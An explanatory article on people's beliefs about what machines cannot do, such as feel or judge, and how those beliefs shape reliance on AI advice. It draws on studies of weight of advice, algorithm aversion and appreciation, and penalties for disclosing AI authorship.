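# Lay theories of what machines cannot do, and how they affect reliance on AI advice

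## What are lay theories of machines, and when is reliance on AI well calibrated?

A lay theory is a belief about how something works that a person holds without special training. People have lay theories of illness, the economy and machines. They may believe, for example, that a machine has no feelings, or that it applies rules without understanding them. People draw on these beliefs when they decide whether to take advice from artificial intelligence (AI). Psychologists and computer scientists study the beliefs and the decisions, and ask whether acting on the beliefs leads people to decide worse than they could have.

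*Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of people who had turned to the chatbot ChatGPT for support, describes a 29-year-old woman who found its answers helpful but "kind of neutral". She felt that it "couldn't understand how I really feel", however supportive its wording was. Her complaint was about what the chatbot is rather than what it told her. Participants who also felt that it couldn't understand them found its support less effective as a result.

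In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) use "theory of machine" to mean a person's beliefs about what goes into an algorithm, how the algorithm processes it, and how valuable the output is. The term is modeled on "theory of mind", which psychologists use for how people understand other minds.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI's advice, while trust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed it.

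Over-reliance means giving AI advice more weight than its accuracy justifies, and under-reliance means giving it less. Reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with how good the AI is at the task, compared with whatever the person would otherwise rely on. Even a mediocre AI's advice can therefore justify considerable weight if the person would otherwise be guessing, while someone who already knows the answer has little reason to rely on an excellent AI.

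### From "machines lack X" to "machines are bad at this"

Remarks like the one above often lead on to an inference:

1. Machines lack X, where X is feeling, judgement, understanding or something of the kind.
2. This task needs X.
3. So a machine's advice on this task is poor.

Members of the public interviewed for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* thought that a robot without emotions and empathy would do its work badly, because it could not understand what patients need or how they react to a procedure.

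The first premise is about a machine's inner life, but the conclusion is about the quality of its output, which anyone can check against the facts without settling what, if anything, goes on inside. The premise can therefore be true and the conclusion false. In that case the mistake is in the second step, because the fact that people use X to do the task doesn't show that the task requires X.

In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received advice from an "algorithm" that only averaged the guesses of 415 earlier participants. Its answer was 163 pounds, and the person weighed 164. The algorithm could not see the photograph, but it used guesses from people who had seen it. A language model that has never felt grief may likewise draw on what grieving people have written. Whether it does so well has to be tested task by task,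 and the results may support the lay theory.

Sometimes part of what people want is also something they believe machines can't provide. One interviewee in the healthcare study doubted that anything would replace doctors, because patients need "just human contact". Preferring a human for the sake of contact is not a mistake about accuracy.

It therefore helps to measure what people think of a machine separately from how they fare with it. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) measured both in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, in which 100 employees of a technology company worked through a stressful situation with a chatbot that asked questions and gave no advice. Participants had mixed reactions to the chatbot's expressions of empathy, but their average stress fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, which a survey of reactions alone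 would have missed. The study had no control group, so the fall is weak evidence that the chatbot helped.

### How much weight does advice deserve?

For advice that comes as a number, researchers have a standard measure of reliance. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate. Then:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 156 has moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and found that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser was described as low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high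 quality.

The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first guess, and its average can mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a person who ignores the advice seven times in ten and adopts it three times in ten also averages 0.3, without ever choosing an answer between the first guess and the advice.

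Whether 0.3 is too little depends on how large the errors are on each side. Suppose that the person's errors and the AI's errors both centre on zero and are independent of each other. Write P for the variance of the person's errors (their average squared size) and M for the variance of the machine's. If the person gives the advice weight w, the final estimate has an error variance of

(1 − w)² × P + w² × M

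Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −2(1 − w)P + 2wM = 0, and so

best w = P ÷ (P + M)

The best weight on the AI's advice is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the person's and the AI's error variances. If the adviser is as accurate as the person, that weight is one half, which is the usual rule for advice from a single peer. If an algorithm averages the independent guesses of 314 such peers, its error variance is 1/314 of the person's, so the best weight is 314/315, or practically 1.

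In this calculation, a lay theory is a wrong belief about M. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that beliefs about an AI's accuracy drive the decision to hand a task over to it. Suppose the person's variance is 9 and the AI's is 4. The best weight on the AI's advice is 9/13, or 0.69, and the final variance is 2.77, lower than either has alone. Now suppose the person thinks that a machine without feelings must be bad at this sort of question, and estimates its variance at 16. The weight drops to 9/25, or 0.36, and the final variance is 0.64² × 9 + 0.36² × 4, or about 4.20.

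That is still far better than ignoring the AI, which would leave the variance at 9, but slightly worse than copying the AI without thinking, which would leave it at 4. In general, the extra variance equals (P + M) multiplied by the square of the gap between the weight given and the best weight, so it is small for small calibration errors but grows quickly as they get larger.

Real cases depart from these assumptions. A constant bias in the AI adds its square to M and lowers the best weight on the AI. Correlated errors between the person and the AI reduce the gain from combining their estimates. With a correlation of 0.5 in the example above, the best weight on the AI rises to 0.86 and the lowest attainable variance rises to 3.86.

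An experiment by Love and colleagues allows a rough comparison between the weight people gave a machine's advice and the best weight. Its 89 participants judged the proportion of blue and orange in a display, with a machine recommending an answer. People working alone were off by about 3 percentage points. When the machine's average error rose from 0.75 points to 5.00, the weight people gave it fell from 0.57 to 0.32, which was the right direction. But with the accurate machine, people's final answers were off by 1.58 points on average, while copying the machine would have left them off by only 0.75. If people's own errors were roughly bell-shaped and independent of the machine's, the best weights under the formula are about 0.95 and 0.29. By this estimate, people relied far too little on the accurate machine and about the right amount on the inaccurate one.

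### Why average use is a poor guide

Lay theories differ from task to task, which is a problem for any study that reports only how much people use AI overall. Suppose people think one domain calls for feeling and another is mechanical. In the first, the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 60%, and the person follows the AI in 20% of cases. In the second, the AI is right 60% of the time and the person 70%, and the person follows the AI in 80% of cases. Assume that within each domain the person cannot tell which of the AI's recommendations are right.

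| | AI right | Person right | AI followed | Resulting accuracy | Available by using the better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First domain | 70% | 60% | 20% | 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62% | 70% |
| Second domain | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62% | 70% |

The person loses eight points in each domain, even though their average use of the AI is 50%, which looks moderate and sensible. Perfect calibration would produce the same average here, because the right policy is to always follow the AI in the first domain and never follow it in the second.

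A general campaign to make people trust AI more would not help. If use rose by 20 percentage points in each domain, accuracy would rise to 64% in the first and fall to 60% in the second, leaving the average at 62%.

The same difficulty arises within a single domain. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) consider an AI that gets seven of ten yes-or-no recommendations right and a person who follows seven of the ten. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, they score 100%. If they override three correct ones instead, they score 40%.

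### Measures for yes-or-no advice

When advice is either right or wrong, a measure of reliance has to separate following bad advice from rejecting good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two older measures that don't: the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Both measure how often people follow the AI, but not whether they should have.

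Schemmer and colleagues ask people for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice. They then look only at cases where the AI disagreed with the first answer and either the AI or that answer was right.

| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps own answer | Person switches to the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |

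Relative AI reliance is the share of first-row cases in which the person rightly switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of second-row cases in which the person rightly keeps their answer. Both run from 0 to 1. The method leaves out cases where the AI confirms the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found ten that used this approach and ten that used an older one, which counts people as over-relying if they were already wrong and the AI confirmed their error.

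In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who got the AI's verdict without an explanation switched to its answer in 29.59% of the cases where it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own in 71.87% of the cases where it was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (about 28%) as when it was right, and mostly kept their first answer whatever the advice. The paper takes the low relative AI reliance as a sign of serious under-reliance. It also takes the high relative self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which is doubtful given how little their switching depended on whether the AI was right.

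It is also unclear whether they followed the AI too little. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, while participants were right on 55.5% before any advice. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would therefore have done best to ignore it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe a more general version of this problem. In several experiments, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed the AI too little. Yet in a case-by-case count, most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they followed it too much. They propose comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from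 following the AI at the wrong overall rate, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Lay theories can cause either reliance loss or discrimination loss. A belief that AI is bad at everything causes reliance loss. In the two-domain example, the rate of reliance across both domains together is exactly right, so all eight lost points are discrimination loss.

The distinction also matters when judging attempts to improve reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

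### What a preference cannot show

Much of the research on attitudes to AI asks people whom they would rather hear from, or whose recommendation they would take. The answers are some evidence of people's lay theories, but they cannot by themselves show miscalibration, because the best weight to give advice depends on two error rates, and stated preferences don't measure either. Logg and colleagues raise this objection to studies that compare an algorithm with a human expert such as a doctor. Unless we know how much weight the expert deserves, we can't tell whether people who favour the expert are mistaken.

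Their own results show that people can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In one experiment, people gave a weight of 0.34 to an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates and 0.24 to a single person drawn from the same pool. They clearly preferred the algorithm, but they also under-used it more, since the best weights were about 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person.

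Even when people demonstrably give AI advice too little weight, a lay theory may not be the cause. The person who gives the AI a weight of 0.36 when 0.69 would be best might believe that the AI's variance is 16 instead of 4. But they might also judge the AI correctly and be overconfident about themselves. If they put their own variance at 2.25 instead of 9, the weight is 2.25 ÷ 6.25, which is also 0.36. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can give two groups identical advice, attributed to a person in one group and to an AI in the other. Overconfidence should affect both groups alike, so a difference between them reflects what people believe about the source. Researchers still need a record of who was right to determine which group came closer to the proper weight.

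For some questions, there is no record of accuracy against which to judge people's reliance on advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Researchers can still test whether people treat the same words differently when they think a machine wrote them, but they need a standard other than accuracy to call the difference a mistake.

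## What do people believe machines cannot do?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do: be kind or friendly, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new. Turing noted that people rarely gave reasons for these claims. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useless for anything beyond the narrow purpose each was built for.

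Some items on Turing's list are dated. Few people now complain that computers can't make mistakes. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that most people who don't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracies as one of their reasons. The items about feeling have lasted better. Turing thought it would be idiotic to build a machine just to enjoy strawberries, but he added that friendship between a person and a machine would be harder if the machine couldn't enjoy them, which already links what a machine feels to what it can do.

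### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

Turing's list mixes several complaints, and people still mix them when they say that a machine "doesn't get it".

- **No feeling.** A machine is never sad, afraid or pleased.
- **No intuition or judgement.** A machine can follow rules, but it can't decide well where no rule settles the matter, such as whether a joke will work or a punishment is too harsh.
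- **No understanding.** A machine handles words without grasping what they mean.
- **No regard for the individual.** A machine treats everyone as an average case. Psychologists call the worry that it will do this to oneself uniqueness neglect.

Someone can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. A surgeon may feel nothing for a patient and still judge well when to operate, and a clerk may understand a person's circumstances and still refuse to make an exception. The beliefs also require different evidence. Researchers can check whether an AI's judgements are good and whether its advice changes with the person's circumstances, but they have no agreed test for whether it feels anything. Understanding is hard to test because the word covers both observable performance, such as drawing the right conclusions from a story, and an inner grasp that people imagine behind it.

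### Mind perception

Psychologists use the term mind perception for the way people attribute mental capacities to others, including animals and machines. The best-known measurement of it comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. In an online survey, about 2,400 people compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including an adult man, a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. For each pair, they judged which character was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or making plans.

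Participants' answers about 18 capacities fell along two dimensions. Experience covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, and agency covers capacities such as self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. Participants rated adults high on both and the baby high on experience but low on agency. They gave the robot a moderate amount of agency and hardly any experience, which means they saw it as able to think and plan to some extent but barely able to feel.

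This fits the belief that machines have no feeling, but it is less informative about the other three beliefs. None of the 18 capacities was about grasping meaning or attending to what is particular to a person. Recognizing emotions fell under agency rather than experience, so people could consistently believe that a machine feels nothing and yet can tell how someone feels.

The study is also old, and it included only one robot. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies, in which researchers found one, two or three dimensions, depending on the study. People in these studies still perceive less mind in AI systems than in living things.

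### Reason and feeling in decisions

A machine that doesn't feel might make decisions differently from a person. Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026), in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, asked 100 people to complete a sentence about what either "a typical person" or an AI bases decisions on, using a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average was 8.35 for the AI and 4.33 for the person. The paper describes this as a belief that AI is driven by reason and humans by emotion, but the ratings support the part about humans less strongly, since 4.33 is only a little below the midpoint of 5.

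A single scale forces people to trade reason off against feeling, so 101 people in a second study rated the two separately, for both a typical person and an AI. Subtracting the reason rating from the feeling rating gives a score between −8 and 8. AI scored −5.78 and humans 1.68, so the pattern was not just a product of the single scale.

Neither study shows that people think AI makes bad decisions. Someone who rates an AI at 9 may admire its logic or think it misses everything logic can't capture. The same belief can also contribute to the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are accurate and impartial.

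The third study tested whether the belief changes people's own choices. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Participants learned that the proposer was either another participant or a recently developed AI, and all received an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar. People often reject such offers because they find them unfair.

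Of the participants who thought they were playing with an AI, 49.2% (153 of 311) accepted, compared with 37.5% (118 of 315) of those who thought they were playing with a person. Because the descriptions were randomly assigned, they very probably caused the difference.

It is less clear whether a belief in the AI's rationality explains this. Participants who saw the proposer as more reason-driven were more likely to accept, but they answered the questions about the proposer after choosing, and may have fitted their answers to their choice. Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people may not expect an AI to follow norms of fairness. Participants may also have found little satisfaction in punishing a machine by depriving it of 90 cents.

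The game also suggests that people hold the belief less firmly about a particular AI than about AI in general. On the same kind of score as in the second study, the AI proposer got −1.27 and the human proposer 1.48, a gap of 2.75 points compared with 7.46 in that study. The comparison is rough because the questions were worded differently, but an abstract question about "an AI" may well overstate what people believe about the system they are dealing with.

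### Which tasks seem to need feeling?

People who believe that machines don't feel will think less of a machine's work only if they also think the work requires feeling. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked about both beliefs in a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things, such as sights, sounds, pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. About half of each group then said which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled human. The table gives the share who said so for each task.

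| Task | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Make a film that resonates with people | 51% | 30% |
| Compose evocative music | 46% | 27% |
| Act as a teacher | 38% | 23% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 27% | 19% |
| Write a bestseller | 26% | 16% |
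| Compose a top-40 song | 24% | 13% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

For each of these tasks, the public was more likely than the researchers to think that feeling is necessary. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the difference was statistically significant for all except the scientific theory and the blockbuster film.

Yet the two groups ranked the tasks similarly. Both put being a therapist at the top and making money at the bottom, and both thought an AI needs feeling more to make evocative music than to make a hit song. The public apparently doesn't see art as a single domain closed to machines. About a quarter thought an AI would need subjective experience to write a bestseller, but more than half thought it would need this to write a complex book.

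Researchers and the public differed little on whether machines feel. The median researcher put the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. The medians were 25% and 30% for 2034, and 70% and 60% for 2100. None of these differences was significant after correction. However, the public thought it more likely that AI will never have subjective experience, giving this an average probability of 37%, compared with the researchers' 29%.

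So the main disagreement is about what the work requires. The researchers aren't necessarily right about this, since expertise in machine learning is not expertise in therapy or law, and 43% of them also thought that a therapist needs subjective experience. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, so the sample may not be typical of the field.

### Beliefs that people voice unprompted

Survey questions can suggest beliefs that respondents did not already hold. Unprompted remarks avoid this problem. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examines such remarks in 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients and trained human counsellors at a crisis helpline in India. In 1,157 of these conversations (1.5%), the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

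The researchers used a language model to label the beliefs about AI that these clients expressed. The most common was that AI lacks empathy (226 conversations), followed by beliefs that it is untrustworthy (156) and unhelpful (150). Only 35 clients suggested that AI might be helpful. Two clients said they would prefer an AI, and 250 made clear that they did not want one.

These counts are imperfect evidence of what people believe. The 226 conversations are about a fifth of those in which clients suspected an AI, and 0.3% of all conversations. Most clients who asked whether they were talking to a machine said nothing about what machines are like. People who contact a human helpline are not representative of the public, and the language model's labels for beliefs agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

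The category combines two beliefs. The researchers' labelling guide defined it as the view that AI "cannot emotionally understand, relate, or connect", and gave "You can't understand how I feel" as an example. Someone who says this may mean that a machine has no feelings of its own, or that it has not understood the speaker's.

Some people in these conversations found the replies cold and concluded that they came from a machine. Studies usually examine the reverse inference, in which people learn that they are talking to a machine and conclude that it lacks empathy. "You are a bot right?" one client wrote, adding "I feel ignored". The researchers linked the suspicion to unanswered questions in 231 cases, repetitive replies in 188 and impersonal ones in 161, but found no clear trigger in 601. For some clients, then, "machine" seems to mean a way of treating people, which is closest to the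 belief that machines have no regard for the individual.

### What national surveys add

In YouGov's July 2026 poll, *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, Americans compared AI with humans on factual knowledge, complex reasoning and creativity. On factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better and 18% thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% worse, and on creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse. These results suggest doubt about machines' imagination more than a general belief that machines can't think.

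People rate AI much lower at emotional work. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* found that in spring 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI was worse at therapy than professionals, 14% thought it was about equal and 10% thought it was better. Half expected it to still be worse in ten years. YouGov's *What do Britons think AI chatbots are good at?* found similar views in Britain. Only 12% thought a chatbot would make a good therapist and 12% trusted one for relationship advice, although Britons did think chatbots were good at sums and general knowledge.

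These opinions are changing slowly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still rate AI below people on every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026. The share who think AI is worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but barely changed for hiring recommendations. Most of the shift was toward thinking that AI is about as good as people, not better.

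Polls of this kind measure what people conclude about AI, but not why. Someone may think AI is bad at therapy because they believe it has no feelings, or because they have read about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice. The second reason is about performance and does not require a theory of machine minds.

### Where do the beliefs come from?

In *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*, which summarizes their research for policymakers, Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest that fictional characters such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Data in *Star Trek* may have taught people to think of AI as cold and logical. The researchers did not test this.

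The idea is plausible, but fiction is full of machines that do have feelings, and HAL itself says it is afraid as an astronaut shuts it down. Most people also don't think of such characters first. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what technology comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and only about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Fiction could still influence people's beliefs, since someone who pictures ChatGPT can imagine that its mind works like Data's.

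Turing attributed these beliefs to people's experience with machines, and there is some evidence for this. In YouGov's July poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate it above humans on all three kinds of question. But people who already think well of AI presumably use it more, so the poll can't show which came first. The gap between AI researchers and the public doesn't show that experience is the cause either, because the two groups differ in much more than their experience with AI.

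Experiments have tested how public messaging affects beliefs about AI. Pauketat and colleagues gave 2,702 people short descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing it as sentient increased how much mind people saw in it, and by more than describing it as autonomous did. It also made the AI seem more autonomous, even though being able to feel doesn't imply being able to govern oneself. In a different experiment, a video changed people's beliefs about AI.

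What people hear about an AI can therefore change their beliefs about it, at least for the length of a study. Finding out whether advertising and news coverage produced the beliefs people already hold would require following the same people over years.

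## Do people ignore good AI advice on matters of taste and intuition?

The tasks people don't trust algorithms with tend to be those they think require feeling or intuition. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People thought algorithms were better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, which they saw as very objective tasks, meaning ones that involve measurable facts. They thought human experts were better at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners, which they saw as subjective tasks, meaning ones that depend more on opinion or intuition.

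Castelo and colleagues think the pattern arises because people credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition, and so expect an algorithm to do badly wherever a human would use emotion or intuition. If that is right, people should rely on an algorithm more once they are persuaded that the task is less about feeling than they thought, or that algorithms are better with feeling than they thought. The researchers tried to increase reliance in both ways.

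Stakes and familiarity matter as well as subjectivity. People were less willing to rely on algorithms when the stakes were high, and more willing when they had used them before. For example, taste in films is highly personal, but many people are used to taking recommendations from Netflix.

### Dating advice and stock prices

One experiment ran four Facebook advertisements, each offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, the click rate was 2.1% for the human and 0.5% for the algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treated as equal.

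Clicks have an advantage over survey answers, because people who click on an ad aren't trying to give a researcher a sensible answer. But the experiment didn't measure how good either adviser was, so the four-to-one preference for the human may have been justified. Facebook's software also selects which users see an ad, so the four audiences may have differed. And some people may prefer to talk to a human about love. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates the belief that algorithms are less able from a plain dislike of choosing them, and either could explain the click rates.

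*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports another experiment, which compared two ads for algorithmic dating advice. One only mentioned the algorithm, while the other added that, according to studies, "using objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date". The second ad drew more clicks. Castelo and colleagues take this as evidence that people will use an algorithm more when the task seems more objective. They may be right, but the extra line also told readers that the method works, which is a reason to click however objective dating seems to them.

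The best evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment in which participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Some read that stock prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. To make algorithms seem more human-like, the researchers also told some participants about algorithms that create art and music and understand emotions. The table gives average reliance on the algorithm in each group.

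| Description of the task | Algorithms seem less human-like | Algorithms seem more human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Subjective | 0.22 | 0.36 |

As the mechanism predicts, describing the task as subjective cut reliance by almost half among participants who hadn't read about artistic and emotionally perceptive algorithms, but made little difference among those who had.

It also suggests that some participants relied on the algorithm far too much or too little. An algorithm doesn't get better or worse at predicting a stock index when someone describes the index differently, so the right amount of reliance was presumably the same in every group. The groups at 0.41 and 0.22 can't both have been close to that amount, though the results don't show which was closer. The information that restored reliance was also barely relevant, since being able to compose music is weak evidence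 of being able to forecast share prices.

A more relevant remedy would be to show people evidence that the algorithm outperforms humans. Castelo and colleagues report that such evidence is less likely to convince people when the task seems subjective. Some of this may be stubbornness, but success is also harder to define for such tasks than for driving directions. Someone who hears that an algorithm picks better romantic partners can reasonably ask whether "better" means more second dates or happier marriages.

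### Predicting what people find funny

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied advice about which jokes someone will find funny. They measured how accurate the advice was and whether people used it.

Cass Sunstein described an early version of the research in a column for Valley News (2016). Sixty-one pairs of people who had come to a Chicago museum together, most of them friends or relatives, rated the same 12 jokes. Each person then saw their partner's ratings of four jokes and predicted the partner's ratings of the other eight. They competed with a recommender system, which used ratings from 454 people to estimate how someone's ratings of any four jokes relate to their ratings of the rest.

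Such a system can predict which jokes a person will like without having a sense of humour. If people who liked the first two jokes and disliked the next two also tended to like a fifth, the system predicts that the next person with the same pattern will like the fifth as well. Although a friend knows the person better, the system has far more data on how other people reacted to the jokes.

The joke-picking system outperformed strangers, friends and family. *It's No Joke* quotes a 2020 Forbes article by Dina Gerdeman that describes a test with 75 pairs of people. Algorithms picked the jokes people found funniest 61% of the time, compared with 57% for humans, even though 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years.

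Yeomans and colleagues found that people were averse to relying on the system even though it was more accurate than the human source, so this was under-reliance and not just a preference for humans. But they lost little by it. The Valley News column describes the system as "a lot better" than people, but by Gerdeman's figures, someone who always trusted the human would lose about four good picks in a hundred. Some people might lose nothing. *Recommendation as Generalization* cites a 2008 study in which even strangers could beat automated recommenders for users with atypical tastes.

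The aversion also had a somewhat different source from the one Castelo and colleagues propose. It came partly from a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand. People apparently felt they could follow how a person would choose a joke, but not how a computer would. Someone can believe this and still think the computer chooses well. The remedy is also different, which is to explain how the system works instead of making it seem more human.

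### Poems, stories and pictures

Experiments on creative work often measure the label effect, which is the change in how people judge the same poem or story when they think an AI made it.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 such experiments on creative writing, run between March 2023 and June 2024 with about 27,000 participants. Learning that AI was involved lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. ChatGPT wrote most of the pieces, but people also liked prize-winning human stories less when the researchers attributed them to AI.

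Two of these experiments bear on the idea that people mark AI down because they think it can't feel. In one, the penalty was about the same whether participants judged a story's artistry or its objective quality and coherence. In the other, first reading an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities made no detectable difference, although similar information had raised people's reliance on a stock forecast.

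The difference may be that readers want a story, unlike a forecast, to come from a person with something to say, even if they accept that an AI writes well. In every experiment by Raj and colleagues that measured authenticity, readers found the supposed AI work less authentic, and this statistically accounted for their lower ratings. This preference isn't a mistake about quality, but it makes low ratings for work people know to be AI's poor evidence that the work is bad.

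The penalty is also small enough for a study to miss. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave people one of two 200-word stories by Anthropic's AI model Claude, and attributed it to a human writer, to Claude or to nobody. Among the 254 participants they analysed, average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain. But that drop of about 4% is close to the average that Raj and colleagues found, and the sample was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. Stories with no label had the lowest average rating, 4.37. The labels clearly changed how much work people thought had gone into the story, with a typical estimate of 148 minutes for the human writer and 6 minutes for Claude.

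When people aren't told who made something, they tend to assume that a human made it if they like it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was human-made. The median respondent got 60% right. Respondents judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when other people judged the same pictures. The two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both made by AI. Even among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI-made favourite.

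These people took the test through a blog, so they weren't a cross-section of the public. They also named a favourite after judging all the pictures, and some may have chosen from those they had already decided were human. But the same pattern appeared when people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people did this for ten poems, five of them by AI. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a human had written it, even though the AI poems got higher ratings overall.

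Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, found much the same with Czech poetry. Their 126 participants correctly guessed whether a poem was by a human or an AI 45.8% of the time, no better than chance. They rated poems lower when they believed an AI had written them, although the AI poems were rated at least as highly as the human ones on average.

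People who reason this way will find it hard to learn from experience that AI can make good art. If they love an AI picture and conclude that a human made it, they learn nothing about AI, and the mediocre pictures they attribute to AI confirm what they already thought. Such mistakes may be common. In the picture test, between a third and about two fifths of respondents, whatever their opinion of AI art, had an AI-made favourite that they took for human work.

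### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm, including on tasks that look subjective. They gave everyone the same advice and varied only the description of its source. When 215 people forecast songs' positions on the Billboard chart, they gave the advice a weight of 0.37 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if they thought it came from 275 other participants.

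In another experiment, 286 people read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike and saw a photograph of a potential date. They predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find the date, and how much they would enjoy having dinner together. The weight of advice was 0.38 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.26 when it came from 48 other people.

The researchers call this effect algorithm appreciation. They asked 119 academics, mostly through a mailing list for decision researchers, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the academics wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

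Differences in the human alternatives to the algorithm make the results easier to reconcile. The Facebook ads offered a human adviser, and joke recommendations can come from a friend, but participants in the dating experiment could turn only to strangers, who knew no more about Julia than the participants did. Believing that machines lack feeling gives someone little reason to prefer a stranger's guess. *Recommendation as Generalization* also cites earlier work by Logg in which people preferred human experts to algorithms for subjective decisions.

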